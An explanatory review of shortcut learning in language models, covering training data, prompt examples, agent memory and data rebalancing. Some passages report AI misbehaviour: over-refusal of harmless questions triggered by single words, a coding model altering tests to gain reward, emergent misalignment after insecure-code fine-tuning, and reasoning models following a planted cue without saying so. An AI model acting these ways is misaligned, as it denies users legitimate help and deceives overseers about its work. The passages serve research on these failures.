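| Asks who made another company's AI model | Names Ai2 | 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it |
| Contains LaTeX, a notation for formulas | Invents the output of a maths program it cannot run | LaTeX occurs in 23% of the prompts in one maths dataset and 0.07% of those in the others; 65% of the answers in that dataset use the program |
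| Mentions the iPhone 13 | Refuses harmless questions | Several examples refuse to give technical details of this phone |

The second row shows that very few examples can be enough: its 220 prompts are about 0.02% of the 940,000 in the dataset. Refusals that depend on single words also occur elsewhere. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) found that some small models with additional training against malicious instructions refused 25 to 71% of 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass", while the models they were built from refused none. A version trained by Meta showed no such increase.

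These shortcuts can also distort benchmark scores. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the imaginary program 50% more often and its accuracy fell. They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which ask for very short answers. The model then wrote 70% less and scored 14% lower, while Qwen2-7B, a model with different post-training, hardly changed.

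TURF's counts are only a starting point for an explanation. A feature can have a high count simply because it is common throughout the data, and TURF does not compare the count with the feature's overall frequency. Establishing a cause requires changing the data and retraining the model.

### What happens when the data change?

Tülu 3 sometimes denied true facts about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he had not. The likely source was a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the training answers always correct the user. This group has no minority examples, which would be questions of the same form about the real inventor.

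Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples and of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing the denials or adding questions about real inventions made the models less likely to deny true facts. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the rate of wrongful denials, so datasets can reinforce one another's shortcuts.

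A second experiment examined a harmless pattern in Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the training answers to problems in that format. Models trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When models were trained on a mix of answers with and without the phrase, how often they used it depended on the mix.

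These experiments are good evidence that the data caused the two behaviours, but they covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and not the reinforcement learning that follows in the full training process. The same explanation is plausible but untested for the commercial models.

Models can also learn unintended behavior that is much broader than a response to a word or format. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets this as shortcut learning, because the training examples fit both the narrow task and a more general harmful trait. In a 32-billion-parameter model, a training method that blocked new reliance on the trait removed all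 the misaligned answers and kept 98% of task performance, so the model did not need the trait to learn the task.

### Sentence patterns as cues

The grammar of a request can also be a cue to its topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) study syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" follows the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with this pattern are about countries, a model might answer "France" because of the pattern.

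To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was always neutral, so a country might follow "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", while a genre followed a different phrase with the same meaning. They then changed either the words or the pattern:

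| Test sentence | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, words with opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same pattern, random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, reworded freely | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another subject area | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The models gave the same answers when the words meant the opposite, but accuracy more than halved in two of the three models when the pattern came from another subject area. Accuracy was low with random words, so the pattern alone was not enough. The neutral wording makes these results harder to interpret because, apart from the subject of the sentence, the pattern was the only indication of which fact the model had to supply. A model that relied on the pattern was therefore partly using the information it had.

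Shaib and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning them. They asked the models to classify the sentiment of tweets, and replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% with familiar patterns to 36% with unfamiliar ones, and OLMo-2-7B's fell from 85% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy did not differ.

Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A model that answers one version correctly will probably also answer a version with synonyms correctly, so we would expect a gap between familiar and unfamiliar patterns in any model that is sensitive to wording, whether or not it ties patterns to subjects. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, but their reason is that they could not confirm whether these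 models had trained on the data in question. They did not test reasoning models.

### Answering without the video

Developers can try to prevent a shortcut by removing every training example that a model can solve with it. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) tried this in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, using models that answer multiple-choice questions about short videos. The options described similar actions, such as moving an object left or right. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model each question three times without the video, shuffling the options, and discarded the question if the model was right every time. This removed about 10% of the questions, and they fine-tuned the model on the rest.

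| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Training task, after fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Different benchmark, before | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Different benchmark, after | 61.1% | 38.3% |

After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered half of the training task's questions without seeing the video, about twice as many as it would have by guessing. It learned this shortcut by the end of the first pass through the data. Training on 1,000 questions was enough to produce the shortcut, and more data strengthened it. Text-only accuracy rose by at least 20 percentage points in all seven models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters and came from five language-model families.

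The filter failed because it removed only questions that the model could already answer from the text, leaving other regularities that it could learn during fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues did not identify these regularities, but randomising the order of the options hardly helped. One candidate is the way wrong options were added. Eight of the 16 groups of actions contained only two possible answers, so the researchers added two options that were never correct in those groups. These groups make up 43% of the test questions. A model that learned to rule out the added options and guessed between the others would score about 36% overall, compared with 26% for pure guessing. That would explain only part of the increase.

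On the second benchmark, fine-tuning raised text-only accuracy but not accuracy with the video. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the filter leaves the original model below chance, so a model that guessed would appear to have improved. Fine-tuning had some benefit outside the training task, since accuracy with the video rose on four of five further benchmarks. The model did not need the shortcut for its gains, because a version of fine-tuning that blocked most of the shortcut reached 89.2% on the training task.

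### The same data, with and without the shortcut

In the robot-control experiments by Gerigk and colleagues, reliance on camera angle varied greatly between models. When the camera angles differed most, three models trained on the same demonstrations as SmolVLA followed the angle in essentially every swapped trial. SmolVLA never followed the angle, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of those trials.

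In another simulation, the background was brown when the robot had to place a block on the left and white when it had to place the block on the right. SmolVLA again ignored the background, but a version without its earlier training on other robot tasks followed the background every time. Training on more varied tasks may therefore have helped the model use its instructions.

Gerigk and colleagues also tested a physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour matched the side in training, SmolVLA never took the shortcut. When a blue towel in the background also matched the side, SmolVLA took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials with the cues swapped, and a variant with an older vision-language component took it in all of them. Both models completed every trial when the cues matched the instruction. These results come from one trained model per condition,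 but they show that a model can ignore a weak cue and still follow a stronger combination.

### Do larger models take fewer shortcuts?

Most of the evidence suggests that size alone does not prevent shortcuts. Tülu 3 has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Murray and colleagues measured three habits in them, including very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. The smallest model showed the habits most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. In the robot experiments, SmolVLA was much smaller than two of the three models that followed the camera angle in nearly every swapped trial. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language component with the one that had the best average benchmark scores gave it a high shortcut rate.

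Some evidence favors larger models. Larger OLMo-2 models handled freely reworded questions better, as long as the questions stayed within their usual subject area. The search for wrongful contradictions and refusals found far fewer in Opus 4.5 than in Haiku 4.5. But it found slightly more unneeded code in Opus, and more than three times as many cases of analysis that ignored the user's other needs. Opus and Haiku may also differ in their training data, so we cannot attribute any of these differences to size.

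The commercial models in the SURF experiments date from late 2025, and these figures may not hold for the newer models their makers have since released. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis included a newer model, Grok 4.7, in their noun-deletion test, and it still scored above chance on MNLI. That test measures how much models rely on the words left in inference problems after the nouns are deleted, so it cannot show whether chunky post-training has become less of a problem.

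### Does reinforcement learning remove shortcuts?

Reinforcement learning might weaken shortcuts because it rewards a model for results instead of for imitating examples. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Chu and colleagues whose title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, expresses this view (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). After fine-tuning Tülu 3, its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with rewards for answers that a program can check. Murray and colleagues found that the learned habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker in these stages, but generally did not disappear. The imaginary maths program persisted even through the final stage, which rewarded correct maths answers.

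Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examines why some models get better at maths even with random or incorrect rewards, and attributes the effect to the range of training prompts. Such training can improve performance if the range is narrow and the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, but random rewards make the model worse if the range is broad.

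Reinforcement learning and training on preferences can also create shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning learned to associate tool use with incidental cues. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) attributes excessive formatting and flattery to spurious correlations in data about which answers people prefer. A single score for each answer makes these correlations hard to notice because it does not record why one answer was better than another.

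Exploiting a flawed reward resembles shortcut learning in that the model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. But a model can learn a spurious feature even when all the training labels are correct, and the failure appears when the correlation breaks. A flawed reward gives the wrong behaviour a high score during training. A coding model that gets its reward by altering the tests, for instance, fails at the training tasks themselves, and more tasks with the same loophole would not help. During reinforcement learning, a model also produces the answers it learns from, so it can discover a loophole that no human-written example contains. The two problems can occur together when the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Reward models often rely on spurious features such as the length of an answer (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues,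 2025, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*), so a language model can earn a higher reward by writing more.

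## Can the examples in a prompt create a shortcut?

Post-training can build a shortcut into a model's weights. A prompt can also create one without changing the weights, if the examples in it fit more than one rule. Suppose someone uses these examples to teach a model to label reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful | 1 |
| Best noodles in town | 1 |
| The hotel room smelled of smoke | 0 |
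| The film dragged on for hours | 0 |

The author probably wants a 1 for positive reviews. But both positive examples also mention food and neither negative one does, so "1 if the review mentions food" fits equally well. The two rules disagree on other reviews:

| New review | Sentiment rule | Food rule |
|---|---|---|
| The burger was cold and greasy | 0 | 1 |
| The concert was a delight | 1 | 0 |

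Adding the example "The fish was stale", labelled 0, would rule out the food rule. Without such an example, the model's choice of rule depends on preferences it acquired in training. Those preferences can be wrong for the task, since a user looking for restaurant reviews would intend the food rule.

### Which rule do models prefer?

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used such prompts to test two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The first, davinci, was only pretrained, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 examples that fitted both a dataset's usual rule and an alternative, such as the length of the review. The labels, 0 and 1, did not reveal the task. The researchers then gave the models 1,200 conflict tests.

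Both models generally preferred sentiment to the alternatives. They differed on natural language inference, where davinci followed word overlap instead of entailment on 69.5% of the conflict tests and text-davinci-002 did so on 39.2%. The overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in fine-tuned BERT can therefore also arise from a prompt. Instruction training may have weakened the shortcut in text-davinci-002, but the two models also had different pretraining data.

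Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the alternative rule. The table shows how often the models followed it on conflict tests, averaged over all datasets and features:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation in each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
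| Half of the examples contradict the usual rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, the alternative rule was right on all 16 examples and the usual rule on only 8, which is no better than guessing. A classifier trained only on these examples would get no evidence for the usual rule, but text-davinci-002 still gave that rule's answer on nearly half of the conflict tests.

Steering worked best for features related to meaning. When the alternative feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, meaningful labels raised text-davinci-002's use of that feature from 28.7% to 95.5%. When the alternative was word overlap, none of the changes raised the model's use of it above 52%.

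### Planted cues and model size

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added artificial cues to prompts with four labelled examples. They put a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." at the end of every example with one label, then added the same cue to test items with the other label. The table shows accuracy on movie reviews for GPT-2 and for OPT, a family of models from Meta.

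| Model | No cue | Word as cue | Sentence as cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% | 12% | 15% |
| OPT, 1.3B parameters | 90% | 84% | 68% |
| OPT, 2.7B | 86% | 85% | 59% |
| OPT, 6.7B | 94% | 85% | 70% |
| OPT, 13B | 96% | 75% | 62% |

Accuracy changed by only a few points when the cue appeared just in the prompt or just in the test item, so the models must have linked the cue to the label. A Shakespearean writing style also worked as a cue. In prompts with eight examples, a single example with the cue lowered accuracy more than four did.

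Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more prone to these shortcuts, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-2 base scored around chance even without a cue, so it had little accuracy to lose. The largest OPT model lost more accuracy than the smallest in six of eight classification comparisons, but less in all four comparisons where the task was to extract a director's name or a departure date.

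These two experiments do not seem to have been directly replicated on models from 2025 and 2026, so the nearest evidence comes from related tests. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) used multiple-choice questions on computer science and made the same option, such as A, correct in all five worked examples but wrong in the test question. This changed accuracy most in smaller models but also affected larger ones.

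*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a test in which a black square marked the correct option in every example. When they switched to the marked option in the final question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet admitted using the square 3% of the time, and three reasoning models did so 17 to 35% of the time. These figures do not measure how often the models switched. In one case, Gemini calculated the answer as A in its written reasoning but chose the marked option because the examples suggested that the user wanted it. A model can therefore follow a cue because it treats the examples as instructions, even when it can solve the problem.

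A prompt can also bias answers through the frequency of its labels and the order of its examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged 200 answers to questions about videos, of which human judges accepted 56.5%. Llama accepted 86.0% when three of the four examples in its prompt were acceptances, but 58.0% when only one was, so the examples biased it towards acceptance but not towards rejection. The set with three acceptances also had a different mix of questions, which may have contributed. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that choosing different examples changed accuracy only about 14% more than reordering the same ones, and that GPT-5-nano was especially sensitive to order. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), adding examples makes order less important on tasks without reasoning but more important when the examples include written-out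 reasoning. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), some attention heads favoured later examples but others cancelled this, so reordering twelve examples left the average result unchanged.

### When do more examples help?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes in-context learning as a gradual change of belief. The model starts with a preference from training, called a prior, and the examples shift it. For two competing rules, a simplified version of this account is

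log(odds) = log(prior odds) + N^(1−α) · e

N is the number of examples, and e is the average evidence per example. The evidence from an example is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's probability under one rule and its probability under the other. As with training steps in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, an α above zero makes each additional example count for less. The probability that the model uses a rule follows an S-shaped curve as evidence accumulates.

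If every example fits both rules equally well, e is zero, so even a thousand examples leave the prior unchanged. Only examples on which the rules disagree can change it. Suppose a model's prior favours the sentiment rule over the food rule by 20 to 1, but the user wants the food rule. If each contrasting example favours the food rule by 4 to 1, a prompt containing only contrasting examples needs three to make the food rule more likely than the sentiment rule at α = 0, and five at α = 0.5.

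Randomly chosen examples may not include any where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If a shortcut is right 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 random examples include no such case, and a 0.6% chance that 100 include none. A user who suspects a shortcut can get much of the benefit of a long prompt by adding a few examples where the shortcut fails.

This account fits Si and colleagues' finding that changes to the prompt worked least well against a strong preference for another rule. It does not explain why Tang and colleagues found that a cue generally did less damage as they increased the number of examples from two to eight, even though the added examples presumably fitted both rules. It also does not explain why one example with the cue did more damage than four.

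Users cannot observe a model's prior directly, and asking the same question repeatedly may not reveal that a prompt is ambiguous. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), coding models received incomplete task descriptions. On versions of one benchmark, a model's ten programs for a task all behaved the same way in 50 to 73% of cases. The prior can also change when a developer updates the model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models often guess requirements missing from a prompt, but their performance on these requirements is more likely to get worse after an update. Both studies concern missing instructions, but the same problems could arise with ambiguous examples.

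### Training a model to discount spurious features

Users do not always know which feature is spurious, so Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train a transformer to discount such features on its own. Their main task was again to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the spurious feature. A pretrained image network turned each image into a vector. The 80-million-parameter transformer then received the vectors for up to 512 labelled images, followed by the vector for a query image.

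Ordinary training on such sequences failed for two reasons. Every sequence posed the same task, so the transformer memorised it and ignored the examples. In the worst-performing group of images, its accuracy was 87.0% with 4 examples and 84.8% with 512. The background also matched the bird in most of the training queries, so relying on it was rarely penalised. The researchers made two changes:

- **Shuffled inputs.** They rearranged the numbers in the image vectors, using a new order for each sequence, so a memorised rule no longer worked.
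- **Balanced queries.** The background matched the bird in 90% of the examples but only half of the queries. A transformer that picked up the background rule from the examples would therefore be wrong on half of the queries. A query followed every example, so the transformer practised with prompts of every length.

The table shows accuracy in the worst group with 512 examples. For the right-hand column, the researchers added a signal to each vector that revealed the background perfectly.

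| Method | Original vectors | Strong background signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Shuffled inputs | 92.6% | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries | 86.9% | 82.1% |
| Both changes | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% |

GroupDRO, a standard method, trains a new classifier on the 512 examples and minimises the error in the worst group. Shuffling alone was probably enough for the original vectors because they contained little information about the background. When the background was more available, the transformer needed both changes.

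The transformer trained with both changes on the original vectors could also learn new tasks that had no spurious features. Given 100 examples, it distinguished between two bird species with 99.7% accuracy. But it had not learned to discount spurious features in general. On the vectors with the strong background signal, it scored 0% on minority examples. When the task was to identify the background and the bird was the spurious feature, its accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% in the worst group. Removing the correlation from the examples raised its overall accuracy on this task to only 58.5%, which suggests that it had learned to ignore this background feature specifically.

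Harutyunyan and colleagues then trained transformers on many tasks, each with its own spurious feature. They took pairs from 191 categories of plants and animals. In 10% of the examples from each category, they replaced some of the numbers in the vector with those of the other category, so the replaced positions indicated the right category only 90% of the time. On pairs of unfamiliar categories, the best version of the transformer scored 99.1% on minority examples, about the same as GroupDRO.

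This version also worked on the bird task, which it hadn't been trained on. With 256 examples, its accuracy in the worst group was 92.2%, compared with 89.8% for GroupDRO. But with the strong background signal, it scored 2.3% and GroupDRO scored 78.6%. It performed well until the added signal was about 40% as long as an average image vector. The training therefore carried over to new tasks and new spurious features, but not to a spurious feature much stronger than those in training.

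The method also requires training data with labels for the spurious feature. Artificial tasks provide these labels automatically, but their spurious features may not resemble those in real prompts.

### When an agent's own records mislead it

Examples in a prompt can also come from the model's own past. Many AI agents store records of earlier attempts and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. A misleading record can affect many later tasks, and the agent's resulting actions can become further misleading records. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), from May 2026, distinguishes three sources of spurious correlations in such records:

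- **A recorded common cause.** When a household agent has to heat something, it retrieves records that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. It may learn to go there whenever a record mentions one, whatever the task.
- **An unrecorded common cause.** A user's unstated preference, for example, can influence both what the agent stores and which action is right.
- **Selective storage.** Suppose an agent stores an attempt only if it succeeded or used an unusual tool. All stored attempts without the tool were then successes, so the tool will seem harmful even if it makes no difference.

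The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models. On household tasks, Qwen3.6-27B without a memory system was 51.9% accurate and relied on the spurious patterns in 7–16% of cases, depending on the type of pattern. With a memory system called AriGraph, its accuracy rose to 86.2%, but its reliance on the patterns rose to 46–77%. A system that retrieves relevant records well also retrieves misleading ones that look relevant.

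Their remedy, CAMEL, changes how the agent stores and retrieves records but leaves the language model unchanged. It represents each record as a vector and works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the average vector of the records written in the same situation, which leaves what is specific to each record.
2. It decides whether to store a record by comparing it with existing ones, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. This avoids selective storage based on success.
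3. During retrieval, it identifies features that differ more between situations than within them, and gives a lower rank to records that depend heavily on those features.

The table shows how often agents using Llama 4 Maverick relied on patterns with an unrecorded common cause, before and after the researchers added CAMEL to two memory systems.

| Task | G-Memory | AriGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 57.6% → 38.3% | 61.8% → 42.5% |
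| Science experiments | 63.4% → 44.1% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| Long conversations | 39.5% → 20.2% | 44.9% → 25.6% |
| Online shopping | 58.4% → 39.1% | 81.7% → 62.4% |

Accuracy on tasks without spurious patterns also rose in all eight combinations. But every reduction in the table is exactly 19.3 percentage points. The reduction for recorded common causes is 19.0 points in seven of the eight combinations, and for selective storage 18.4 points in seven of the eight. Separate experiments on such different tasks would not normally give results that match to a tenth of a point, so the evidence for CAMEL is weak until other researchers reproduce it. Similar caution applies to the figures on how memory increases reliance on spurious patterns, which come from the same paper.

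## Does rebalancing, filtering or rewriting the data remove a shortcut?

An ambiguous training set, like an ambiguous prompt, needs examples on which the competing rules disagree. Developers who know the spurious feature can add such examples or change the mix of data until the feature no longer predicts the label. If they don't know the feature, they have to search for it or guess which examples depend on it, which is less reliable.

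### Balancing the groups

Take the earlier dataset of 1,000 examples, in which a cue indicates the correct label 95% of the time. Label and cue divide it into four groups, two with 475 examples and two with 25. Developers can balance the groups in several ways:

| Method | Examples per pass through the data | Different minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only 25 examples from each group | 100 | 50 |
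| Show each minority example 19 times | 1,900 | 50 |
| Multiply the loss on minority examples by 19 | 1,000 | 50 |

Each method makes the cue correct only half of the time, so following it no longer lowers the loss. The first discards 90% of the data. The other two keep all of it, but they rely on the same 50 minority examples, which a large network can memorise.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Idrissi and colleagues compared data balancing with more elaborate methods. Balancing achieved about the same accuracy on the worst-performing group and trained faster. Group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them, so a developer with only a small set of examples labelled for the spurious feature may do best to use it for choosing the model.

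Balancing also works on recent language models. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. The first was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and gender matched occupation in 95% of the training data. The second was to judge whether a maths solution was correct, and each prompt ended with the user's opinion of the solution. One opinion appeared with 95% of the solutions that had one label and 5% of those that had the other. The test data reversed both correlations.

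AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. After ordinary fine-tuning on the whole text, the models' average AUROC was 0.271 on occupations and 0.062 on maths, so they mostly followed the cue to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on balanced data raised these scores to 0.938 and 0.688.

However, the number of groups doubles with each added two-valued feature. Two labels and ten such features make 2,048 groups, many of which will be empty. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their logic puzzles.

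### Adding minority examples

The data may not need to be fully balanced. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu and colleagues concluded that pretrained models such as BERT owe much of their robustness to the few minority examples already in the training data, from which they generalise better than models without pretraining.

Under the compression account, adding even a few minority examples can matter. Balancing the 1,000 examples by addition alone would take 900 new minority examples, but adding only 50 nearly doubles the minority share. If nothing else changes, the intended rule should then overtake the shortcut after about a third fewer examples.

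The new examples have to vary in other ways, or they introduce a new shortcut, as the passive sentences did when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT.

### Editing one thing at a time

Counterfactual augmentation creates the missing examples by editing existing ones. If the spurious feature is known, the edit can change it and keep the label. Adding a cue-reversed copy of each of the 1,000 examples gives 2,000 examples, and the cue matches the label in exactly half of them.

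Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton took the opposite approach, one that doesn't require a list of spurious features, in *Learning the difference that makes a difference with counterfactually-augmented data* (2020). They asked people to edit film reviews and natural language inference problems as little as possible while changing the label. "A gripping thriller with a clever ending" might become "A dull thriller with a predictable ending". Every word the editors leave alone, such as "thriller", then appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. Models trained only on the originals did poorly on the edited texts and vice versa, while models trained on both did well on both.

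But the editors also leave useful words unchanged. If they only swap adjectives, a phrase such as "I left halfway through" will appear with both labels and look uninformative, although it is good evidence of a negative review. Joshi and He found this effect in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). Models trained on the edited data learned to use the features that the editors had changed, but this training could keep them from learning other features of the intended rule.

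Joshi and He also found that such data can strengthen an existing shortcut. Suppose "not" occurs in 100 hypotheses of an inference dataset, 60 of which contradict their premise. If editors then create 200 new contradictions by inserting "not", 260 of the 300 hypotheses containing the word will be contradictions, or 87% instead of 60%. More edits of the same kind would strengthen the shortcut further, so the variety of the edits matters more than their number.

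Generated images also did not help much in one study until the training objective made the network ignore the new backgrounds. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, gave each bird in the waterbird dataset four new backgrounds and trained ResNet-50, an image network that is not a transformer. With GroupDRO, a method that minimises the worst group's error, accuracy in the worst group was 89.6% with the generated images. The paper lists 91.6% for GroupDRO without them. Accuracy reached 92.5% only when the researchers first trained the network to represent the same bird in the same way on every background.

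### Selecting examples by difficulty

If developers don't know the spurious feature, they can select examples by difficulty instead. Once a model has learned a shortcut, the examples that the shortcut solves are easy for it and the minority examples are hard. Removing easy examples or repeating hard ones should therefore weaken the shortcut.

Filtering works only if the shortcut is visible when the filter runs, which is why the filter that Shin and colleagues applied to video questions failed. Filtering also wastes useful data, because examples can be easy for legitimate reasons. To balance the 1,000 examples, a filter would have to remove 900 of the 950 on which the cue is right, including many that would help the model learn the intended rule.

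*Just Train Twice* (2021) instead trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. *UNMASK* tested this on BERT. The method lowered accuracy on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset similar to MNLI, from 80.1% to 75.4%. On a dataset of toxic comments, the first model misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the method to work. A first model that fits its training data well makes few errors to reweight, even if it relies on a shortcut.

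*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* avoids this problem by using the loss early in training. The researchers train a small model with 70 million parameters on a third of the data and record its loss on every example at five points. They sort the loss curves into two clusters and repeat the examples in the cluster with the higher average loss. This cluster held about 38% of the examples in a collection of 262,000 maths problems and answers.

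Fine-tuning on the altered data improved four language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, by up to 18% in relative terms. The extra training steps do not explain the gain, because repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy. Repeating the hard examples and also rephrasing them with a language model worked best. Rephrasing alone helped less than repeating alone, probably because only about half of the rephrased versions were still hard.

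The selected examples are useful for learning maths, but the researchers measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and used no conflict test, so these results don't show that the models stopped using a shortcut. An example can also have a high loss because it requires a long calculation or because its answer is wrong. Repeating wrong answers would do harm in a dataset with many labelling errors.

### Finding the shortcut automatically

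Developers can also have a language model look for the spurious features. *UNMASK* does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. One such program might check whether the hypothesis contains "never".
2. The patterns run on the data. Only those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part go on to the next step.
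3. A second test checks whether the trained model uses the pattern. GPT-4o edits an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and another language model checks the edit. If the model's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the pattern counts as a shortcut.
4. The same programs divide the training data into groups, which developers can balance or reweight.

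On MNLI, the search selected ten patterns, including several kinds of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT used nine, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. A strong correlation in the data was not enough to create a shortcut. Combining "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither model used this pattern.

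The best remedy for BERT on HANS was a product of experts. A small model sees only the suspicious patterns, and training multiplies its probabilities by those of the main model. If the small model gives the correct label 95%, and the main model is still undecided, the combined error is 5%. On a minority example, where the small model gives the correct label only 5%, the combined error is 95%. In the dataset of 1,000 examples, the 950 ordinary ones and the 50 minority ones would then push equally hard:

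950 × 0.05 = 50 × 0.95 = 47.5

This uses gradient starvation deliberately. The small model already supplies the shortcut, so the main model receives little gradient to learn it. Developers use only the main model at test time.

Combined with additional reweighting, this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 percentage points to 65.0%, and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points from a higher starting point. BERT's score is still far below the 100% that McCoy and colleagues achieved by adding HANS-like examples, but they relied on knowing which sentences the test contained, while *UNMASK* used no such information.

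In the toxic comment data, hostile comments often mention certain groups, such as religious or sexual minorities, so models misjudge harmless comments that mention these groups. The table gives BERT's accuracy in the worst group after researchers retrained its final layer on balanced groups, using features found in different ways.

| How the features were found | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No balancing | 59.0% |
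| Single words that predict the label | 64.8% |
| Single words that also pass the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| Language model's proposals, untested | 65.1% |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8% |

Earlier researchers reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. The single-word method found only insults, while *UNMASK* found terms for six of the dataset's eight groups, all except men and women. But the ranking depended on the remedy, and with a product of experts the single words scored 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for the patterns from *UNMASK*.

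*UNMASK* misses shortcuts based on tone or topic because it relies on programs that return true or false, which can detect a word or a length but not these qualities. Its edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. Removing one pattern also sometimes required removing others.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Balancing and discovery both require deciding which correlations to remove. Gardner and colleagues proposed a strict standard in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argued that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. If there are two equally common labels, every word should occur equally often with each.

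Their test measures how far a word departs from this standard:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀ · (1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. If 240 of 400 examples with "never" have the label "contradiction", and there are two labels, then p is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.5:

z = 0.1 / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4

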